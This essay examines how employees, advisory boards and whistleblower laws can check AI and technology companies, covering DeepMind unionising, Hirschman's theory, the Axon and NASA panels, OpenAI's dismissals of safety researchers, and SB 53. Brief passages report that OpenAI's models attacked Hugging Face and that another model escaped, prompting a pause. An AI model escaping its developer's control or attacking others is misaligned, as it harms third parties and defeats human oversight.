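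DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. Two weeks later it declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). By December the staff were preparing for a formal vote. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account based on interviews with union supporters, reports that about 1,200 people would be covered and a simple majority of votes would decide. The organisers hope for a turnout above 50%. If turnout only just passed that level, the union could win with about 300 votes, a quarter of those covered, and managers could then question how many people it spoke for.

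Google has let a third union, Prospect, into its British offices. Prospect may recruit there after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) describes the agreement as a chance to speak to employees across the country. The agreement doesn't amount to union recognition, and Google doesn't have to bargain with Prospect.

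A union victory at DeepMind might not give staff a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that the company argues staff could negotiate only about matters such as holiday pay and hours. Its legal argument is reasonable, because British law can force an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides could agree to discuss more, but the union would have to persuade or pressure Google to do so. Strikes would also carry some legal risk, because British law protects them only in disputes about matters such as terms of employment and the allocation of work. A dispute over who must work on a weapons project might qualify, but one over whether Google should sell to an army probably wouldn't.

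Recognition could still help protect researchers who speak out or refuse a project. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's contracts ban researchers for life from making negative comments about the company, and that the company is considering changing this after public criticism. A union could press for the change in writing and pay for lawyers if DeepMind tried to enforce the old clause. It could also represent a researcher disciplined for refusing a project, even if it had no right to bargain over the project.

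## Resignation, public dissent and dismissal

Staff with no union can still object to a decision, and resign if nobody listens. Hirschman set out these two responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though competition from lorries for freight ought to have forced it to improve. The customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to lorries, and public money could cover the lost revenue.

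Exit can therefore weaken voice by removing the people most willing to speak up. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. An overseer probably has the most influence while still in the post but able to leave. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, keeps people in an organisation long enough to try to change it, though it may also keep them there long after they have stopped trying.

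### Officials who stayed silent on Vietnam

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House until 1966. In a 1968 Atlantic article, "How Could Vietnam Happen?", he tried to explain why so many officials who doubted the war had said so little. He blamed what he called the "effectiveness trap". An official who objects too often loses influence, so it seems wise to let the current decision pass and save the objection for a more important one. When that decision comes, the same reasoning applies again. The trap also stops people from resigning, because they would lose the chance to influence later decisions.

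Officials who did object could have just as little effect. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against escalating the war. By Thomson's account, his colleagues responded by making him their in-house devil's advocate and asking him to speak every so often. Ball presumably felt he had done his duty, the others felt they had heard both sides, and the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

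Hirschman used Thomson's article in his book and added that an official known for objecting becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount the objections before hearing them. He also observed that the more harm an organisation might do, the more its worried members feel they must stay to prevent it. Ball left in 1966 without a public protest.

Thomson was describing people he had worked with, and he was guessing at what Ball felt. We can't know whether the president would have taken some step sooner without Ball's objections. But experiments give some support to the idea that an official critic is easier to ignore than a sincere one.

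The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two such experiments in 2001. Small groups discussed a case, such as how much compensation an injured person should receive, while one member argued against the majority. In some groups this member appeared to disagree sincerely, and in others everyone knew that the experimenters had asked for a devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for what they already believed, even when they knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view. Ball was in roughly the same situation as that devil's advocate.

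These were short discussions of invented cases, and they measured people's thinking more than their decisions. A devil's advocate may be better than no critic at all. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when someone criticised an expert's advice than when nobody challenged it. A company that wants criticism but has no sincere critics could reasonably appoint a devil's advocate, but it would be a mistake to ask a sincere critic to play that role.

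### When a firm gives way

The calculation that decides whether a firm follows unwelcome advice also decides whether it gives in to someone who threatens to resign. The firm yields when

chance that the objection becomes public × loss this causes > gain from going ahead

Suppose a product would earn a firm 10 units of profit, and a public row over it would cost 40. The firm then gives way if the chance of a row is above 25%. Secrecy, timing and numbers can each change the answer:

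| Situation | Chance of publicity | Loss | Expected loss | Gain from going ahead | Does the firm yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser who will probably stay quiet | 10% | 40 | 4 | 10 | No |
| One adviser who will probably speak | 60% | 40 | 24 | 10 | Yes |
| The same adviser, whose contract forbids giving details | 60% | 15 | 9 | 10 | No |
| The same adviser, after the firm has signed contracts with customers | 60% | 40 | 24 | 30 | No |
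| Nine advisers who will each probably stay quiet | 61% | 40 | 24.5 | 10 | Yes |

A secrecy agreement can protect a firm without silencing people completely. Someone who resigns over "serious concerns" but can't describe them gives journalists little to report, so the resignation does the firm less harm. If the agreement also makes people afraid to speak at all, publicity becomes less likely too.

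Timing matters because backing out gets more expensive. In the fourth row, the firm would have to pay its customers another 20 to cancel, so going ahead is now worth 30. Resigning also works differently from threatening to resign, because once the news is out, the firm has already suffered some of the loss and will give way only if doing so repairs enough of the damage. The three FDA advisers who resigned over aducanumab left after the agency had approved the drug, and the approval stood.

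The last row assumes that each of the nine advisers has a 10% chance of going public and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. In practice advisers watch each other, and all nine may stay silent because nobody wants to go first. But if they agree to act together, the firm can't dismiss the complaint as one person's grudge, and the loss is probably larger.

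The model leaves out several factors. Managers have to guess the chance of publicity and may guess too low. The manager who decides may also earn a bonus from the launch while the shareholders bear the loss. The model also omits what the objector loses by speaking, which often determines whether a threat to speak is believable.

### Axon's drones

Axon makes Taser electric stun weapons and body cameras for the police. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and the following year it accepted the board's advice to keep facial recognition off its cameras. The board then spent more than a year considering whether a few police forces should test a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial.

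Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones, linked to a network of surveillance cameras, to stop school shootings. The plan went much further than the police trial the board had just rejected. Board members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and they publicly criticised it on the day of the announcement.

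Three days later Axon paused the project and said in its statement that some members were leaving. On 6 June nine of them published a joint resignation, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. One of the nine was Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.

The timing makes it hard to tell how much the resignations achieved. Parents, journalists and civil liberties groups had also objected, and Axon might have backed down even if no one had resigned. But the members followed the model. They objected before the company had built the product or signed up any schools, they could cite a recorded vote, and most of them left together. Their contracts evidently let them explain why they left.

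The board's members had helped to stop Axon's Taser drone in 2022, and the company still hadn't put one on sale by the end of 2025. Axon replaced the board with an advisory council, and in 2024 it expanded its drone business and launched software that uses AI to draft police reports. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list. The old board had once persuaded Axon to give up such a product, but its members were no longer there to object. Smith called the test early field research rather than a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had resigned from the old board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate.

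### NASA's safety panel

Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. The panel could only advise. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Days later the New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members, along with two consultants, after the panel warned of safety problems in the shuttle fleet. NASA said it had wanted to bring in new people.

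That August, the board investigating the accident criticised the panel for having too little influence. All nine members resigned in September, saying their departure would let NASA rebuild the panel. NASA appointed new members within about two months. A 2005 law then required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to the head of NASA, and to assess whether NASA was following the accident board's recommendations.

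The new panel has been willing to embarrass NASA and its contractors. At a public meeting in February 2020, its members revealed something NASA and Boeing had not yet told the public: a Boeing capsule had flown an uncrewed test with a second software fault that could have destroyed it. A panel that reported only to NASA might have raised the fault just as firmly in private, but Congress and Boeing's customers wouldn't have heard about it so soon.

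The seven deaths gave Congress a much stronger reason to act than the panel's nine resignations did, so the resignations probably contributed only a little. The case is still a useful contrast with Axon because Congress funds NASA and could change the panel's legal position without NASA's agreement. Nobody had that kind of authority over Axon's board, so Axon designed the replacement itself. NASA's administrator still appoints the stronger panel's members, which is an obvious weakness.

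### The price of speaking at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage, OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

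OpenAI probably didn't need to carry out the threat. If most people sign, the threat costs the firm nothing and greatly reduces the chance that an objection becomes public. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so outsiders who noticed that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI could easily have concluded that those staff had little to criticise.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks they worried about came from legal activity.

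### A resignation that 100 million people read about

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, a day or two before Christiano joined OpenAI's board. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff didn't understand how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff did, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

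Posts by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of the AI companies, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

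Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but when Coxon did, two senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. Their agreement made it much harder to describe Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Unlike him, they could also keep raising the problem inside the company.

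In the following three weeks, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, OpenAI made a similar pledge, and AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. Congress did less, and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

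The executives may have been planning to speak regardless of Coxon's resignation. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company's September pause followed another escape by one of its models. The resignation probably brought the executives' statements forward and made them more prominent, but the companies kept the right to go back on them.

One person's resignation also has limited power to slow a race between companies. Coxon criticised both leading companies, so a customer shocked by his posts had no obviously safer rival to switch to. A company that pauses alone also loses business to those that continue. Suppose a company would lose 10 by pausing alone, but only 2 if its rivals paused too. If it expected to lose 4 from bad publicity by continuing, it would join a general pause but wouldn't pause alone.

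### The letter on pacing

In July, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at several companies had tried to change those terms with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The tools would let each company check that its rivals had slowed down too. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 people had signed by September, and Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them.

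Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than writing one alone. If a company were willing to dismiss five critics, a lone critic would be in serious danger, but each of 394 signers would face a risk of about 1% if all were equally likely to be chosen. The signers also kept their jobs, their access and their daily influence on the models.

The letter was safe partly because its request was mild. It was addressed to the government and called for tools to slow development, without demanding that anyone stop on a particular date. Executives could agree with it without giving up much. It gave later demands a common vocabulary and showed how many staff were worried, but executives could ignore it without risking 394 resignations. OpenAI's staff did threaten to resign in November 2023, and they got what they wanted within days.

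### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing" in this sense, lost her job at OpenAI about two months after the letter. The company dismissed her along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and the news became public on 1 October. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. A week later the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Between them, the letter and their posts give this account:

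| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it |
| Balesni | Helped to investigate the attack, and worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much with outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and had senior support |
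| Wang | Helped to lead the work on safety cases | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing and never told him which conversation was the problem. The three also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They pointed out that the story had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

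OpenAI told NPR that each of the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

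Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential work or inviting a lawsuit, and most employers would take it seriously if someone read an executive's email. The company was also trying to tighten its security after a bad summer. But two of the three say that OpenAI faulted them for contact with outsiders that their jobs required, and nobody has reported that any of them was warned first. The three had different jobs and allegedly did different things, yet they lost their positions at the same time. That could mean that OpenAI investigated thoroughly or that it was looking for reasons to remove them.

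OpenAI could settle part of this without publishing secrets. It could let an outside lawyer read the evidence and report whether the rules existed in writing when the three allegedly broke them, and whether the company had treated other staff the same way. If it didn't want an outsider, its own Safety and Security Committee could commission the report.

The three wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They had a motive to say so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But such fear would be natural even if OpenAI acted fairly. Engineers who learn that a colleague lost his job for sending METR a particular file can avoid sending that file, but if they learn only that it had something to do with METR, they will probably avoid METR. A vague accusation therefore discourages more people than a precise one, and it does most harm to work that depends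 on outsiders, such as the embedded assessments OpenAI began that November.

OpenAI chose METR as one of those assessors, so the researchers' worst fear about METR did not come true. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would take little effort.

Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan for erotic content in ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. An honest company would find it just as hard to prove that it had not retaliated.

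### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with this problem of proof quite well. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee need only show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court deciding whether to grant a temporary order against the company must also consider the chilling effect on other staff. Companies may not use contracts to prevent protected reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their response. They must also share the reports with their directors every quarter, so directors can learn of a danger even if no manager wants to tell them. This does not apply to a director whom the report accuses.

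The protection for reporting dangers is hard to qualify for. It covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". The FindLaw text defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't count. The danger that erotic chats pose to teenagers wouldn't count either, however serious, unless the company was also breaking a law.

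Any employee can also report a breach of SB 53 itself under California's general whistleblower law, and this route may prove more useful. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that a company skipped a promised test can therefore report it without estimating how many people might die.

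Neither route would clearly have helped the three researchers. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Neither METR nor a journalist is on that list, so an employee dismissed for telling either about a danger could not rely on that section, even if everything he said was true. LawAI adds that the law does not protect outside evaluators and generally excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire contractors to test their models. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, changes to the bill included removing contractors.

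The fines are also small. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, at $500 million a year. A successful lawsuit could cost the company far more.

| | Status | Whose warnings about dangers it protects | Size of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
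| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody's | None stated |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill from May 2025 | AI employees, with contractors added in a later version | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security |

New York lawmakers removed a section of the original RAISE Act that protected employees, contractors and others, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The removal leaves a smaller gap than it appears to, because the state's general whistleblower law already covers some contractors and protects people who report a serious danger to the public, even if nothing illegal has happened. According to LawAI, harm to a single person can count as such a danger.

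The federal bill would give people across the country something closer to New York's standard. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far. It would protect reports made inside the company as well as outside it, and would stop employers from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration. They also describe a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, which has its own protections. Congress had passed none of these by late August, when they wrote.

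A good law is worth having because it makes it less risky for staff to warn a public official. But the company has little more to fear than before if that official can neither publish the warning nor act on it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if a danger breaks no law, and that the state agency that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

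### Who is left after a resignation

People who resign can no longer vote, run tests or talk to colleagues at work. Suppose 12 people on a team of 30 think the next model is too dangerous to release. If ten of them resign, the doubters fall from 40% of the team to 10%, and a manager who asks for the team's opinion will get a more favorable answer about the same model.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when its staff working on long-term safety fell by nearly half. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo warned those who remained about groupthink, because the majority's opinion and people's incentives determine which views seem reasonable inside a company. He thought he had probably done some good there, but he regretted not leaving earlier.

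The departures he described were uncoordinated, which is close to the worst way to leave. Each one removed a critic and caused a brief news story, and none came with a demand that OpenAI could meet. The Axon members at least left over one decision, for a reason anyone could understand. Coxon left alone, but colleagues inside were willing to support him by name.

Christiano made the opposite choice that same week. He published his estimate of the danger before he took his seat, which made it harder for anyone to claim later that he had found nothing to worry about. He could still end up like Ball, heard politely at every meeting but usually outvoted. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because OpenAI doesn't publish its safety committee's votes.

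Someone in his position can guard against the effectiveness trap by writing down, before joining, which decisions would make them leave, and giving the list to a friend who will ask about it every few months. No study shows that this works. Circumstances may change enough to justify revising the list, but they would then have to explain the change to the friend, which is harder than letting one more decision pass.
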